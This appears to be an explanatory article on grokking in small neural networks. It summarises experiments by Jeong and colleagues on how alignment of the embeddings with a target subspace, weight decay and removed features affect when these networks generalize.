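The rotation toward the target beat the random rotation of equal size on every seed, and the size of the change, the norm and outdated optimizer averages can't explain the difference. This is the best-controlled evidence that a network's features affect when it generalizes.

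Alignment alone doesn't determine how long generalization takes. According to the fitted curve, a network that starts with an alignment of 0.7 generalizes after about 780 steps. A typical run rotated to the same alignment at step 5,000 still took over 20,000 more steps. By step 5,000, the other layers had adapted to the memorized solution, and they probably had to change as well.

Rotating at step 30,000 gave a smaller speed-up of 1.35. Jeong and colleagues expected this, because the network had already made some progress by itself. But part of the drop occurs because the speed-up counts all steps from the start. If a run would have generalized at step 64,000, a change at step 30,000 can speed it up by a factor of 2.1 at most.

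Median alignment also rose in the runs without an intervention, from 0.133 to 0.545 by the time they generalized, and it ended at 0.905. However, eight of these 20 runs ended between 0.33 and 0.57 and still generalized fully, so a network doesn't need to place most of its embedding in the target subspace to generalize.

Early in the delay, these networks mainly learned whether a permutation was odd or even, a feature far too simple for the task. At step 10,000, this feature alone accounted for 96% of the part of their outputs that followed the structure of the task. The memorized part later faded, but this was not enough for the networks to generalize. By step 45,000, that part gave the right answer for only about 2% of all pairs, and test accuracy was still just 2.5%.

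### Removing the necessary features

Jeong and colleagues also calculated the highest accuracy a network could reach without the features it needs. If the embeddings encode only whether each permutation is odd or even, the network can determine whether the answer is odd or even, which leaves 60 possible permutations. Its accuracy over all pairs then cannot exceed $1/60$, whatever its later layers do and however long it trains.

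Across 163 such experiments with 17 groups (sets of elements with a rule for combining them), when some information was missing, final accuracy was on average within 3% of the computed level. When only odd-or-even information was available, all ten networks got exactly 149 of the 8,640 test pairs right. That number depends on the pairs in the test set and how the software breaks ties, and Jeong and colleagues could also calculate it for new test sets.

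These ceilings show that the missing information is necessary, as the proof implies. They don't show that the delay is a search for the 16-dimensional target subspace, because the experiment removed every set of features that can tell all the permutations apart, including larger ones. Jeong and colleagues base their claim about the search on the timing experiments instead.

### What the network has to learn, and how fast

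Jeong and colleagues propose that the target subspace describes the solution training has to find, while explanations based on optimization describe how fast training finds it. Their experiments with weight decay fit this proposal. With random starting embeddings, the median grokking step was 137,600 at a weight decay of 0.25 and 60,800 at a weight decay of 1. At each of the four weight decays they tried, doubling the starting alignment made the network generalize about five to six times sooner. But when they restricted the network to the target subspace, changing the weight decay and gradient noise shifted grokking by only 130 steps.

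The weight norm would then matter mainly because large outputs slow the search, and rounding errors would matter when they stop it. The results of *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* are also consistent with this explanation, because networks generalized only with contrastive groupings that required the right kind of features. Nobody has yet set the alignment and held the norm fixed in the same experiment, which would directly test whether the two effects multiply.

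The division also explains how the delay can vanish while the search remains. With mini-batches, the network takes almost as long to memorize the training data as to generalize, so there is little delay. Even then, restricting the network to the target subspace lowered the grokking step from 19,300 to 260.

So far, the evidence that a search causes the delay comes from tasks with a visible group structure. The subspace restriction worked on 12 groups, speeding up generalization by a factor of 5 to over 1,000 where ordinary training also generalized. It also worked in transformers with up to 12 layers, although in one pair of runs with a six-layer transformer, the ordinary network generalized at step 5,500 and the restricted one at step 12,500. The method for computing the subspace does not apply if an encoder first turns images or other inputs into features, and tasks without algebraic structure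 have no target subspace to compute.

A search for features can't explain every delay either. In ridge regression, and on handwritten digits with enlarged starting weights, the shrinking of the weights explains the delay better.
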